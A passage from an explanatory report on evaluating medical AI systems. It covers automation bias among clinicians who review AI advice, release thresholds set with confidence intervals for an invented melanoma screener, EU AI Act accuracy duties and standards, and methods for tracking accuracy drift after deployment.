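Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues on commission errors, in which people follow wrong automated advice. They gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced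 ones. The experiment shows that wrong advice can mislead radiologists, but it does not measure how often this happens at work, because real systems make far fewer errors and no patient's care depended on the ratings.

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) had ten British screening readers examine 60 mammograms without AI and again six weeks later with it. On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when they used it. Their median specificity on the AI's 14 false alarms rose from 21% to 39%, so they did not simply defer to the AI. The study was small, and everyone read without AI first, so an effect of practice is hard to rule out.

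Eye tracking suggests that AI support can help or harm by changing where readers look. Taib and colleagues found that readers fixated slightly less often on images with cancers that the AI had missed. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists with AI support spent more time on suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast, and their accuracy improved. Directing attention saves effort when the AI marks the right place but leaves less attention for a cancer elsewhere.

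People trained in AI can still be misled by its errors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half the doctors got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the cases. They scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the others. Every doctor had AI advice and training, so the trial does not show how they would have done without either. In a simulation with 223 health professionals, cited in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, wrong AI advice lowered accuracy well below the unaided baseline.

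People can also miss errors in advice they think came from another person. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about equally whether they believed it came from an AI or a human expert.

### People and AI compared with the better of the two

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and both together. It reports differences as g, roughly the number of standard deviations between two averages. On average, the combinations did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

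The result depended strongly on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The combination beat both when people were better (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). One set of experiments used an AI with 73% accuracy on two tasks. People identified 81% of birds correctly alone and 90% with the AI. They recognised fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI, which was four points below the AI's own accuracy. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI, though this cannot be tested with the pooled data.

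The same three researchers now run an automated version of the analysis, in which AI agents find the studies and extract the results. It covers only generative AI, and its studies hardly overlap with the earlier ones. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) reports that the analysis included 420 papers by October 2026. As in the earlier analysis, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people or AI alone (g = −0.35). Only 171 of the 1,955 results allowed the second comparison, and the researchers checked the agents' work on just 30 papers at each stage.

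Results vary widely between experiments, so neither average predicts what will happen in a particular clinic. The comparison with the better of the two is also demanding, because an organisation may not know beforehand which that is. Even so, as AI systems overtake people at more tasks, more reviewers will be less accurate than the systems they check, as the people who judged the hotel reviews were.

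Doctors seem to benefit less than the overall averages suggest. Yesil Science's *AI helps doctors make slightly better diagnoses* (2026) summarises a 2026 meta-analysis of 42 studies, which found that language models improved doctors' diagnostic accuracy only slightly (g = 0.22). In a trial that Sánchez reviews, 50 doctors scored a median of 76% on difficult written cases with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

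Review can also save time without improving accuracy. According to Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026), the ALLIANCE trial gave 82 doctors complex rheumatology cases and either a certified AI tool or ordinary search tools. Both groups' first-choice diagnoses improved by about the same amount, from 22.2% to 33.3% correct with AI and from 23.3% to 35.0% without it. But doctors with the AI took 94 seconds per case, compared with 206 for those without it.

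### When the user is the last check

People who ask a chatbot about their symptoms have to judge the answers themselves. Bean, Payne and colleagues, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested how well this works in a study of 1,298 people in the UK. Each person read one or two of ten medical scenarios, named the conditions that might be responsible, and chose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home.

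When given the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, and the odds of naming one were 1.76 times higher for people without an assigned model. The models alone chose the right course of action in 56.3% of cases, while people using them did so in fewer than 44.2%, about as often as people without an assigned model.

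In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out relevant details, and the user added more symptoms later in only seven of those. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of all conversations, but users often left it out of their answers. Users had to choose from an average of 2.2 suggestions, only 34% of which were correct, and only 39% of the conditions they finally listed were correct.

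The models tested are several generations old, and newer ones may ask better questions. The findings about test methods may hold for longer. The models' scores on medical exam questions were largely uncorrelated with how well people did when using them. Tests in which another language model played the patient gave better results than real people got, and only weakly predicted real people's results.

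### How much protection review gives

Sceptics argue that review fails where people most rely on it. Reviewers tend to follow wrong advice, they look less carefully when a machine reports nothing, and a more accurate system gives them fewer errors to correct and more right answers to change wrongly. They may also lose the skill to notice errors. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. Before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies. Afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI. The study compared the three months before the change with the three months after and was not randomised, so a change in patients could explain some of the drop.

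People can also fail by ignoring good advice. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues report a randomised trial in Kenya of AI Consult, a tool that checks a clinician's notes and plans and raises a red alert for serious problems. Experts rated 92% of 1,000 red alerts as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians fully followed the advice in only 19.5% of these cases, and the experts judged the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow it unjustified in 71.6%.

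Supporters of review can point out that much of the evidence for automation bias comes from small tests with many deliberate errors, while much larger trials under real conditions have found benefits. The strongest of these trials is MASAI, which randomly assigned 105,934 women in Sweden to mammography screening with or without AI. In the AI group, one radiologist read mammograms with an AI risk score of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. In the group without AI, two radiologists read every mammogram.

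*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports a sensitivity of 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Interval cancers were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women, against 1.76 without it). Sánchez adds that the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

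MASAI shows that adding AI to human readers helps, but not whether the readers catch the AI's errors. Eisemann and colleagues provide some evidence on that in a study of 461,818 women at 12 German sites. The AI tagged mammograms it classified as clearly normal. It also had a "safety net" that showed an alert prompting a second look when a radiologist had found nothing suspicious in a mammogram the AI had rated as highly suspicious.

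| Mammograms read with AI support | Women recalled for more tests | Cancers found | Recalls per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI tagged as normal, radiologists disagreed | 1,905 | 20 | 95 |
| Radiologist saw nothing, then accepted the AI's alert | 541 | 204 | 2.7 |

The AI caught many more of the radiologists' misses than they caught of the AI's, with far fewer recalls. The AI's "normal" tag may have made radiologists less careful. Among mammograms that the AI classified as normal, radiologists found 0.13 cancers per 1,000 in the group with AI support and 0.23 per 1,000 in the group without it. These rates are based on only 20 and 25 cancers, and radiologists chose when to use the AI, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Some of the researchers are from Vara, which makes the system.

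When the AI checks a clinician's work, the clinician still makes an independent first judgement, but patients do not necessarily benefit. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), an earlier study of AI Consult over 39,849 visits, found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. In the later randomised trial, Agweyu and colleagues also found better diagnoses and treatment plans in the clinicians' notes. Yet treatment failed for 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, which includes no difference.

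Reviewers might do better if they knew which outputs to doubt. In the 2024 meta-analysis, showing the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average. A more elaborate warning did help in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial with 72 doctors. The doctors could consult ChatGPT-5.1's advice on six cases, and the advice on three of them contained deliberate errors. Half the doctors also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each piece of advice, averaged from the ratings of three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, with an interval of 1.4 to 13.9. The three rating models may spot deliberate errors more easily than errors they would make themselves.

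Sánchez suggests that review works best when checking is quick and easy. A radiologist can look at a marked spot in seconds, but checking a fluent diagnosis may take as much reasoning as making one. This is consistent with the different results of the mammography and GPT-4 trials, though neither trial tested it. Review is a reasonable safeguard where reviewers can verify an output quickly and a trial has shown that they do, but a person's approval of an output is weak evidence that it is right.

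### What an evaluation of the combined decision must measure

An evaluation of human review needs results for the person alone, the system alone and the two together, on comparable cases. Comparing the joint results with the person's shows whether the system helps, and comparing them with the system's shows whether the review helps. The evaluation should also report how many wrong outputs the reviewers corrected and how many right ones they made wrong, with separate counts for misses and false alarms. Counting misses in the melanoma clinics again requires following up a sample of the people whom the screener cleared.

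When a system makes few errors, evaluators can't precisely measure the share that reviewers catch. Among 1,000 outputs from a 95% accurate system, about 50 are wrong. If reviewers catch half of them, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate is 50%, plus or minus about 14 percentage points. Planting extra errors narrows the interval, but reviewers who see an error in every third case may become more suspicious than they would be at work. Evaluators can reduce this problem by planting errors rarely and testing for longer.

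The answer counted as correct must not depend on the decision being tested. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), health workers at two Nigerian clinics drafted a care plan for each patient and could revise it after feedback from a language model. Doctors who had examined the same patients then judged the plans without knowing which ones had AI help, and laboratory tests checked for common conditions.

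The reviewers in the test should be the people who will do the job, with the same screen, workload and time per case. Evaluators should record how long reviewers take and how often they overrule the system. After some months of use, evaluators should test the reviewers again without the system, because reviewers will still have to make decisions when it is unavailable.

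## Deciding whether a system is accurate enough to release

After testing how a system performs, alone or with the people who review its outputs, someone has to decide whether it is good enough for clinics to start using. They usually set an acceptance threshold, the measured performance a system must reach before release. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues consider this the evaluation choice that most plainly involves values, because it sets how much harm people will tolerate. At a sensitivity of 90%, the invented melanoma screener would miss 10 of the 100 melanomas among 10,000 people, and at 85% it would miss 15.

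### The steps of the decision

Outsiders can check a release decision more easily if it follows a fixed order:

1. State the intended use and its limits. The screener is for adults at the clinics, with photographs from clinic cameras or phones, and its output decides who sees a dermatologist.
2. List the possible errors, the harm each one does and who suffers it.
3. Write down the measures, the acceptance thresholds, the comparator, the groups that need separate results and the number of cases.
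4. Test the version that the clinics will use, together with the people who will review its outputs.
5. Compare the results with the thresholds and with what happens to the same patients now.
6. Release the system, restrict it to the uses in which it passed, or refuse.

The draft method in NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) likewise starts from an organisation's own objectives. NIST took comments on it until October 2026.

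If the screener fails overall but does well on patients under 50, the provider may want to sell it for use on only those patients. But if the provider didn't list that group in step 3, the good result may be luck, because a system nearly always does better than its average on some group. A restriction chosen after the test therefore needs a new test.

### A rule for the melanoma screener

Suppose the provider has retrained the screener on more phone photographs and now tests the new version on 385 melanomas. The clinics require the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity to be at least 85%, both overall and in each listed group. The table applies this requirement to several possible results, using the Wilson method for the intervals.

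| Melanomas found | Measured sensitivity | 95% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 346 of 385 | 89.9% | 86.5% to 92.5% | Pass |
| 341 of 385 | 88.6% | 85.0% to 91.4% | Pass, just |
| 339 of 385 | 88.1% | 84.4% to 90.9% | Fail |
| 36 of 40 | 90.0% | 77% to 96% | Fail |
| 39 of 40 | 97.5% | 87% to 99.6% | Pass |

A screener with a true sensitivity of exactly 85% would pass the overall test about one time in 40. If the clinics simply compared the measured figure with 85%, it would pass about half the time. But the stricter rule would also fail a screener with a true sensitivity of 90% about 15% of the time.

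Suppose the screener finds 346 of 385 melanomas, including 36 of the 40 in patients with dark skin. It passes overall but fails for this group, although it found about 90% in both. It fails because 40 melanomas are too few to rule out a sensitivity as low as 77%, not because it has been shown to work worse on dark skin. To pass with 40 melanomas, it would have to find at least 39, and a screener with a true sensitivity of 90% would do that in only 8% of tests. A measured sensitivity of 90% is enough once the group has about 200 melanomas, but at a prevalence of 1%, finding that many means photographing about 20,000 people with dark skin.

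The clinics could collect those cases before releasing the screener. They could release it for everyone except people with dark skin, who would then go without the service because earlier researchers gathered too little data about them. Or they could release it for everyone and have a dermatologist read every photograph of dark skin until there is enough evidence. The last option costs more but probably does the least harm, if the dermatologists have the time.

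Each added group also gives a system another chance to fail because of sampling error. With five groups of 385 melanomas each, a screener with a true sensitivity of 90% in every group would pass all five only about 43% of the time. Evaluators therefore have to set the thresholds, the number of groups and the number of cases together.

The clinics also need a limit on false alarms. For example, they could require the lower end of the interval for specificity to be at least 94%.

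### Why the threshold comes before the test

Suppose the screener finds 339 of the 385 melanomas, and the lower end of the interval is 84.4%, just below the threshold for release. The provider has spent two years on the screener, and someone points out that many fields use 90% intervals, which would raise the lower end to 85.1%. Someone else suggests that 84% was always the more realistic threshold, or that the clinics should look at the F1 score. Each proposal might be reasonable, but nobody would have made it if the screener had found two more melanomas. If the provider can change the criteria after seeing the result, the criteria cannot prevent the release of a screener that fails to meet them.

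Repeating the test also makes a system more likely to pass by chance. A screener with a true sensitivity of 85% that gets five attempts, each on new cases, has about a one in eight chance of passing at least once. The plan should specify how many attempts the provider gets, and the provider should report all of them.

Fixing the threshold before the test also protects the provider, because a hospital that never wanted the system cannot raise the threshold after a good result. The drawback is that people must choose a threshold before they know what is achievable, though a small pilot on separate cases helps. Sometimes a test reveals a harm that nobody had listed, and keeping the old threshold would then be foolish. The people in charge can change it openly, give their reasons and test again on new cases.

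### The comparator

A common source for the 85% is the performance of the people who do the task now. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues ask which people to use, since the best clinician can perform much better than an average one. The invented figures below show how much this choice matters. They use the earlier weighting, in which a miss does as much harm as 50 false alarms, and leave out the cost of anyone's time.

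| Who checks the 10,000 people | Sensitivity | Specificity | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0% | 100% | 5,000 |
| Average general practitioner | 80% | 90% | 1,990 |
| Screener | 90% | 95% | 995 |
| Average dermatologist | 95% | 95% | 745 |
| Best dermatologist | 98% | 97% | 397 |

The best dermatologist shows what accuracy is possible, but she cannot see 10,000 people, so few patients would lose her care if the clinics bought the screener. The average clinician's accuracy is closer to what a patient can expect. "No service at all" is the easiest comparator to beat and to misuse, because people with a worrying mole often do see a general practitioner.

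How accurate a system must be before release depends on whose work it would replace or supplement. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues describe a hospital where dermatologists check high-risk patients every year, while everyone else gets a referral only if a general practitioner notices something. A system that replaces the yearly checks should do better than dermatologists. If it only adds to the general practitioners' visits, lower accuracy may be enough. An entirely new service has no existing service to compare with, so the provider has to argue directly that the remaining harm is acceptable.

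The comparator's accuracy needs measuring as carefully as the system's. If the figure of 80% for general practitioners comes from 100 melanomas, its confidence interval runs from 71% to 87%, so the clinics can't be sure that a screener that scores 85% would be an improvement. Testing both on the same patients makes the comparison fairer and more precise. Even then, a doctor who reads photographs for a study can't touch the mole or ask how long it has been there, so the study may underestimate doctors' accuracy.

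A system may also have higher sensitivity than the doctors but lower specificity. The clinics can then compare the total harm from the system's errors with that from the doctors' errors, using the range of weights that people seriously defend for missed cases and false alarms.

### Asking more of a machine, or less

Some people think that matching a clinician is too low a standard. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues mention three reasons for a higher one: people may find it hard to contest a system's decisions, training the system takes resources, and it may be biased. Also, copies of one system make the same mistakes everywhere. If a general practitioner overlooks a melanoma, another doctor may catch it, but if an AI screener misses it, a second clinic using the same screener will probably miss it too. Systems also often do worse in use than in tests, as the sepsis model did in some hospitals.

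The main argument for releasing a system that is less accurate than a dermatologist is that it can check more people. Suppose the dermatologists have time to see only 2,000 of the 10,000 people, whom the clinics pick at random. They will find 19 of the 20 melanomas in that group and none of the other 80. The less accurate screener can check everyone and finds 90 of the 100. A less accurate system can also be useful if it only sorts the queue, provided that a dermatologist sees the people it puts at the front and the others keep their place. In both cases, requiring the system to match a dermatologist's accuracy would leave more cancers undiscovered.

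These arguments conflict less than they seem to. If decisions are hard to contest, a right to have a doctor look again is a better remedy than a stricter threshold, because higher sensitivity doesn't make a decision easier to contest. The expected drop in accuracy between test and use is a good reason for a margin, because extra accuracy directly offsets it. The argument from reach holds only while the alternative is no service. If a health service buys the screener and then stops hiring dermatologists, the screener should be compared with the dermatologists the service would have hired.

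### Silent trials and staged release

In a silent trial, the system runs on real patients as they arrive, but the staff do not see its outputs and treat everyone as before. This tests the system with the clinics' own cameras, software and patients, without putting patients at risk from its errors. It also keeps the reference labels independent of the system, because doctors make their diagnoses without seeing its alarms.

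If a clinic screens 1,000 people a month, a three-month trial will include only about 30 melanomas. If the system finds 27 of them, the interval for the share detected is 74% to 97%, which is too wide to confirm the test result. The number of alarms is more informative, and it can be counted without reference labels. The original test implies about 175 alarms among 3,000 people, and chance alone would rarely take the count below 150 or above 200. A count of 350 would mean that something about the patients or the photographs differs from the test.

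Silent trials also raise an ethical problem, because the screener will eventually flag someone the doctor has just sent home. The organisers have to decide beforehand whether anyone will look at such cases, and how soon.

Staged release can show how doctors react to alarms, which a silent trial cannot. The provider starts with one or a few clinics and expands only if the results meet conditions it set in advance. Suppose ten clinics each see 10 melanomas a month, and the screener's sensitivity in real use turns out to be 70%. If the fault takes three months to find, the screener will miss 90 melanomas if all ten clinics use it, but 9 if only one does. Finding 21 of that one clinic's 30 melanomas gives an interval of 52% to 83%, entirely below the 85% threshold, so even one clinic can provide enough evidence to stop the release.

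Delaying release can also do harm. If the screener works as well as in the test, and the nine other clinics have no other screening, a three-month delay means they miss about 243 melanomas that it would have caught. Stages should therefore be short where there is no alternative, and can be longer where doctors already do the job well. If the provider randomizes the order in which clinics get the screener, those still waiting also serve as a comparison group.

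### What the EU AI Act requires

In the EU, part of this decision is a legal duty. The AI Act's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy throughout their lifecycle. A system is high-risk if its use is on a list that includes education, law enforcement and public services. It is also high-risk if it is a product that needs an independent safety check under other EU law, or a safety component of one. The melanoma screener would probably fall into this second group, as a medical device.

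Providers have to declare accuracy levels and the measures used in the instructions for use. According to Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, the technical documentation has to justify the choice of measures and give the expected accuracy overall and for the specific people or groups the system is intended to be used on. So it has to include the result of 36 out of 40, even though the overall figure looks fine. Most providers are allowed to assess their own compliance. Deployers have to follow the instructions and monitor the system. Authorities can impose fines of up to €15 million.

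Under the EU AI Act, a system's intended purpose determines the appropriate level of accuracy, and that purpose depends on the provider's advertising as well as the instructions. A provider that tests the screener in clinics but advertises it for home use may therefore have to show that it is accurate enough at home.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of 8 July 2026 that amends the AI Act, postponed their start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses. For products such as medical devices, they now start on 2 August 2028. The lawmakers cited delays in the standards and the slow creation of national authorities.

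The regulation's recitals, which explain its purpose, describe several other changes. If a provider has lawfully sold even one unit of a model before the rules apply, it may keep selling that model without new obligations as long as the design doesn't change. This gives a provider with a doubtful system a reason to rush it to market and then leave it unchanged, which works against the law's aim of accuracy. The Commission may also limit particular duties where sector-specific law protects people equally well. Providers of products such as medical devices will be able to test them in real-world conditions outside the supervised schemes known as regulatory sandboxes, subject to safeguards.

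### The missing standards

The EU AI Act sets no minimum accuracy and leaves the detail to harmonised standards. A provider that follows a standard is presumed to comply with the matching legal duty, but it may also prove compliance in another way. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), in its October 2026 update, records that the standards bodies CEN and Cenelec missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By that update, only one of the standards for high-risk systems had been published, and it covers quality management.

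The standard on accuracy is further behind than it was a year ago. CEN and Cenelec had drafted a joint text on accuracy and robustness, prEN 18229-2, and its comment period closed on 6 January 2026, according to Serbia's standards institute (ISS, 2025). StandICT.eu now lists that number under transparency. Accuracy has become a separate part, prEN 18229-4. The *AI trustworthiness framework* page from DIN, the German standards body, gives 4 August 2026 as the start of that project and lists no draft. It also shows that robustness became Part 5 on the same day. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* says the accuracy part will contain requirements and guidance that are "not specific to any particular sector", so it is unlikely to set an accuracy figure for a particular use such as melanoma screening.

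More specific documents exist in draft. The computer vision draft, which CEN-CENELEC released for comment in March 2026, defines about 40 measures and explains which tasks each one suits. It describes them as "point-in-time measurements under defined test conditions" that do not by themselves guarantee stable performance in every context. A provider that followed the draft perfectly would have correctly measured accuracy at the time of the test, but the law requires accuracy throughout the system's lifecycle. According to *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), from Luxembourg's standards portal, Portail Qualité, this draft was still in development in July 2026, as were the international standards on measuring classifiers and language systems.

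The Commission wants to cut the average time for writing a standard from six years to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). Its plan would also clarify the use of "common specifications", a back-up for when standards are not ready.

### Who should set the number

Critics object that the law leaves the hardest choices to companies with a financial interest in the result. A provider picks the measures, the comparator and the threshold, and in most cases judges its own result. Standards will probably do little to change this. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect them to support correct procedure but leave the value judgements to providers and later to the authorities, because European standards bodies usually avoid such questions. An authority may discover that it disagrees with a provider's threshold only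 after people have been harmed.

The same researchers also give the main reply, that uniform thresholds cannot work, because the Act covers uses as different as exam grading, border control and medical scanners. Even among systems that look for melanoma, a sensitivity of 85% might be more than enough for one that sorts a queue but dangerously low for one that replaces a dermatologist.

That reply is a convincing argument against requiring a single number, but not against requiring a common procedure. A standard could require every provider to name its comparator, set its threshold before the test and apply it to the lower end of the interval. Providers would still choose the threshold, but they would have to defend it. For robustness, *Lost in Vagueness* goes further and proposes standards for particular fields beneath the general ones. A field's standard could include figures for a narrow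 task if the field agrees on them.

Moving the choice to standards committees would raise the question of who sits on them. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman asked the Commission for more openness about how standards bodies write the EU's AI standards (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

### What a declared accuracy must specify

A clinic could do little with a provider's instructions that state only "sensitivity: 90%", even though they seem to declare a level and a measure. Lin and colleagues propose an "evaluation contract", a list of what a claim about a deployed system must specify. They wrote it for comparisons that use operational data, with automated vehicles as the example, but most of it applies equally to figures from pre-release tests.

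| The claim must specify | Automated vehicle | Melanoma screener |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Driving without a human driver | Choosing who should see a dermatologist |
| Outcome | Crashes above a stated severity | Melanoma, confirmed by biopsy or found within a year |
| Exposure | Miles without a driver | 38,500 people, 385 with melanoma |
| Domain | Places, roads, weather, traffic | Adults at the clinics, clinic cameras and phones |
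| Data capture | Who reports crashes, and how | How people without alarms were followed up |
| Comparator | Human drivers in matching conditions | General practitioners, same patients |
| Independence | Who holds the data and who can check them | Who kept the labels and ran the test |

Short claims leave out the domain more often than any other item. In automated driving, engineers call it the operational design domain, meaning the conditions in which the vehicle is supposed to drive itself. A good record on dry city streets is little evidence of how the vehicle will perform on a snowy mountain road, and Lin and colleagues treat the domain as part of the claim.

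A count of failures is informative only alongside exposure, the number of opportunities to fail. US regulators collect reports of crashes that involve automated vehicles, but the reports do not include the miles driven, and one crash can appear several times. A company with more crashes may just have more cars on the road. A study of Waymo's driverless cars accounted for exposure by comparing their crash rate over 7.14 million miles with a benchmark for human drivers, but its conclusion applies only to places and roads like those in the comparison.

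That study also shows why independent evaluation is hard, since only Waymo had the mileage records. Lin and colleagues would still let companies evaluate their own systems, because often nobody else could. They ask companies to disclose their definitions and methods, and they recommend outside audits and controlled access to the data.

They also advise working back, before release, from the claim to the data needed to support it, because some information cannot be recovered later. If the clinics do not store the camera model with each photograph, nobody will be able to tell a year later how the screener performs on a particular phone.

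## Tracking accuracy after release

Before release, evaluators grade a system against reference labels they have collected. Once people use it, the correct answers often arrive late, for some cases only, or never. A bank may not learn of a loan default until months after it lent the money, as Leest and colleagues point out. In the invented melanoma clinics, a biopsy shows within weeks whether an alarm was correct. But if the screener wrongly clears someone, the clinics may find out a year later or, if the patient goes to another hospital, not at all.

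Accuracy can fall a long way after release. *High Time for Pathology AI* cites a study that found some decline over time in 91% of 128 combinations of model and dataset, though that sample is weak evidence about any particular product. Clinics can check for a decline by comparing new inputs with old ones, estimating accuracy without labels, or paying experts to label a random sample. According to *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, monitoring in radiology often relies on less systematic methods, such as informal feedback from users, audits after the fact and incident reports.

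### Comparing new inputs with old ones

A drift detector compares recent inputs with a reference set from the time of the test. One common method, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, looks at a single quantity, such as the brightness of a photograph, and finds the largest gap between the two sets:

D = max over x of |share of new inputs at or below x − share of old inputs at or below x|

With 10,000 old photographs and 200 new ones, chance alone produces a gap above about 0.10 in only 5% of comparisons. With 10,000 new photographs, that threshold falls to about 0.02. A large chain of clinics would therefore get alarms about differences too small to matter, while a small clinic could miss a real change.

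*Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (Almansour and Tonguz, 2026) tested several methods for detecting when new aerial photographs differ from old ones. One classifier's accuracy was 98% on its own collection and 84% on another. Detectors that compared 16, 32 or 64 new images at a time with the old ones generally detected the change more often with larger batches, which take longer to collect. Methods that judged each image separately gave immediate results but distinguished the two collections poorly, with AUCs of 0.71 to 0.77.

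Even a perfect drift detector would not measure accuracy. *Predicting With Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (Guillory, 2021) found that common measures of the distance between old and new inputs did not reliably predict how much accuracy changed under natural shifts. More phone photographs would lower the melanoma screener's accuracy, but a new background colour might not affect it.

The clinics can also monitor outputs, which revealed a problem in the British study of Google's mammography system. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a prospective deployment in which the system ran silently at 12 sites belonging to two screening services. After about two weeks, the researchers saw that it would have recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. They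 had set the threshold with images from 2016, and the deployment took place in 2023. A stricter threshold lowered the rates to 6.7% and 10%, though the second was still about twice the human rate.

The AUC was 0.98, as in the older data, so the system still ranked cases well and mainly needed a different threshold. Radiologists found only 73 cancers among the 9,266 cases, far too few to track sensitivity week by week. The recall rate was easier to monitor, although it varied considerably between weeks.

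If a system always flags the same share of people, its alarm rate can't show whether its accuracy has changed. The US Veterans Health Administration uses an algorithm that ranks patients by their risk of going to hospital or dying within 90 days. Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, applied its original formula to five years of records and examined the tenth of patients with the highest risk scores, a cut-off that several of the administration's offices use.

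| Year of the risk score | 2016 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans flagged | 10% | 10% |
| Narrow accuracy | 89.9% | 89.9% |
| Prevalence of hospital stay or death | 3.8% | 3.0% |
| Precision | 18.3% | 14.3% |

Precision fell by four percentage points, which meant about 18,288 more false alarms, while narrow accuracy did not change. Most of the fall came from the lower prevalence, since precision would have dropped to about 15% even if sensitivity and specificity had stayed the same. The algorithm ranked patients almost as well as before, but anyone who used the flagged group to plan care had a list in which a smaller share of patients were correctly flagged. Kolla and colleagues discovered this only in retrospect, and a dashboard of alarm rates and overall accuracy would not have shown it.

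### Estimating accuracy without labels

Several methods estimate a system's accuracy from its confidence scores. For example, the hypothetical system that names skin conditions was right in 90% of its 1,000 test answers. It gave 400 of those answers a confidence of 99%, 400 a confidence of 97%, 100 a confidence of 70% and 100 a confidence of 46%. It later processes 1,000 new photographs without labels and gives 200 answers a confidence of 99%, 300 a confidence of 97%, 250 a confidence of 70% and 250 a confidence of 46%.

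The simplest method is average confidence. The clinics take the mean of the new confidence scores, which is 77.9%. This estimate of accuracy is correct on average if the scores are still calibrated on the new photographs.

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) introduced average thresholded confidence. On the old labelled cases, the clinics find a confidence threshold such that the share of answers above it equals the accuracy. Here, any threshold between 46% and 70% leaves 90% of the old answers above it. The clinics then report the share of new answers above the same threshold, 75%, as the estimated accuracy. A network that overstates all its scores doesn't distort the estimate, because the fitted threshold is higher too. The method assumes that the share of answers above the threshold still matches the accuracy on new cases.

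Reweighting uses the old labelled cases instead of the new confidence scores:

estimated accuracy = Σ w(x) × [old answer correct] / Σ w(x), where w(x) = P_new(x) / P_old(x)

The clinics can find the weights by training a second classifier to tell new photographs from old ones, using equal numbers of each. If it gives an old photograph a 75% chance of being new, photographs like it are about three times as common now, so that photograph gets a weight of 3. The method assumes that the old set contains every kind of new input and that each kind still has the same correct answers.

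In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) compared confidence-based methods for estimating accuracy on six tasks and 6,572 test settings. Three were classification tasks, including one on skin lesions, and three involved outlining the heart, the prostate or brain lesions in scans. Their tool, MOVAL, fits a separate correction for each class a system can predict, then averages several estimates. The table shows the average gap, in percentage points, between estimated and true accuracy for a skin-lesion network they trained on one collection and tested on seven others.

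| Method | Same correction for all classes | Separate correction for each class |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence, uncorrected | 20.8 | |
| Subtracting the gap seen on old data | 15.3 | 15.1 |
| Temperature scaling | 11.0 | 11.1 |
| Average thresholded confidence | 8.3 | 6.0 |
| Temperature scaling, then a threshold | 6.9 | 4.7 |
| MOVAL's combination | | 3.9 |

MOVAL's average error across all three classification tasks was 3.1 points, compared with 4.9 for the best existing method. Li and colleagues chose a different combination of estimates for each task and measure. If they used the test results to make those choices, a new user should expect somewhat larger errors.

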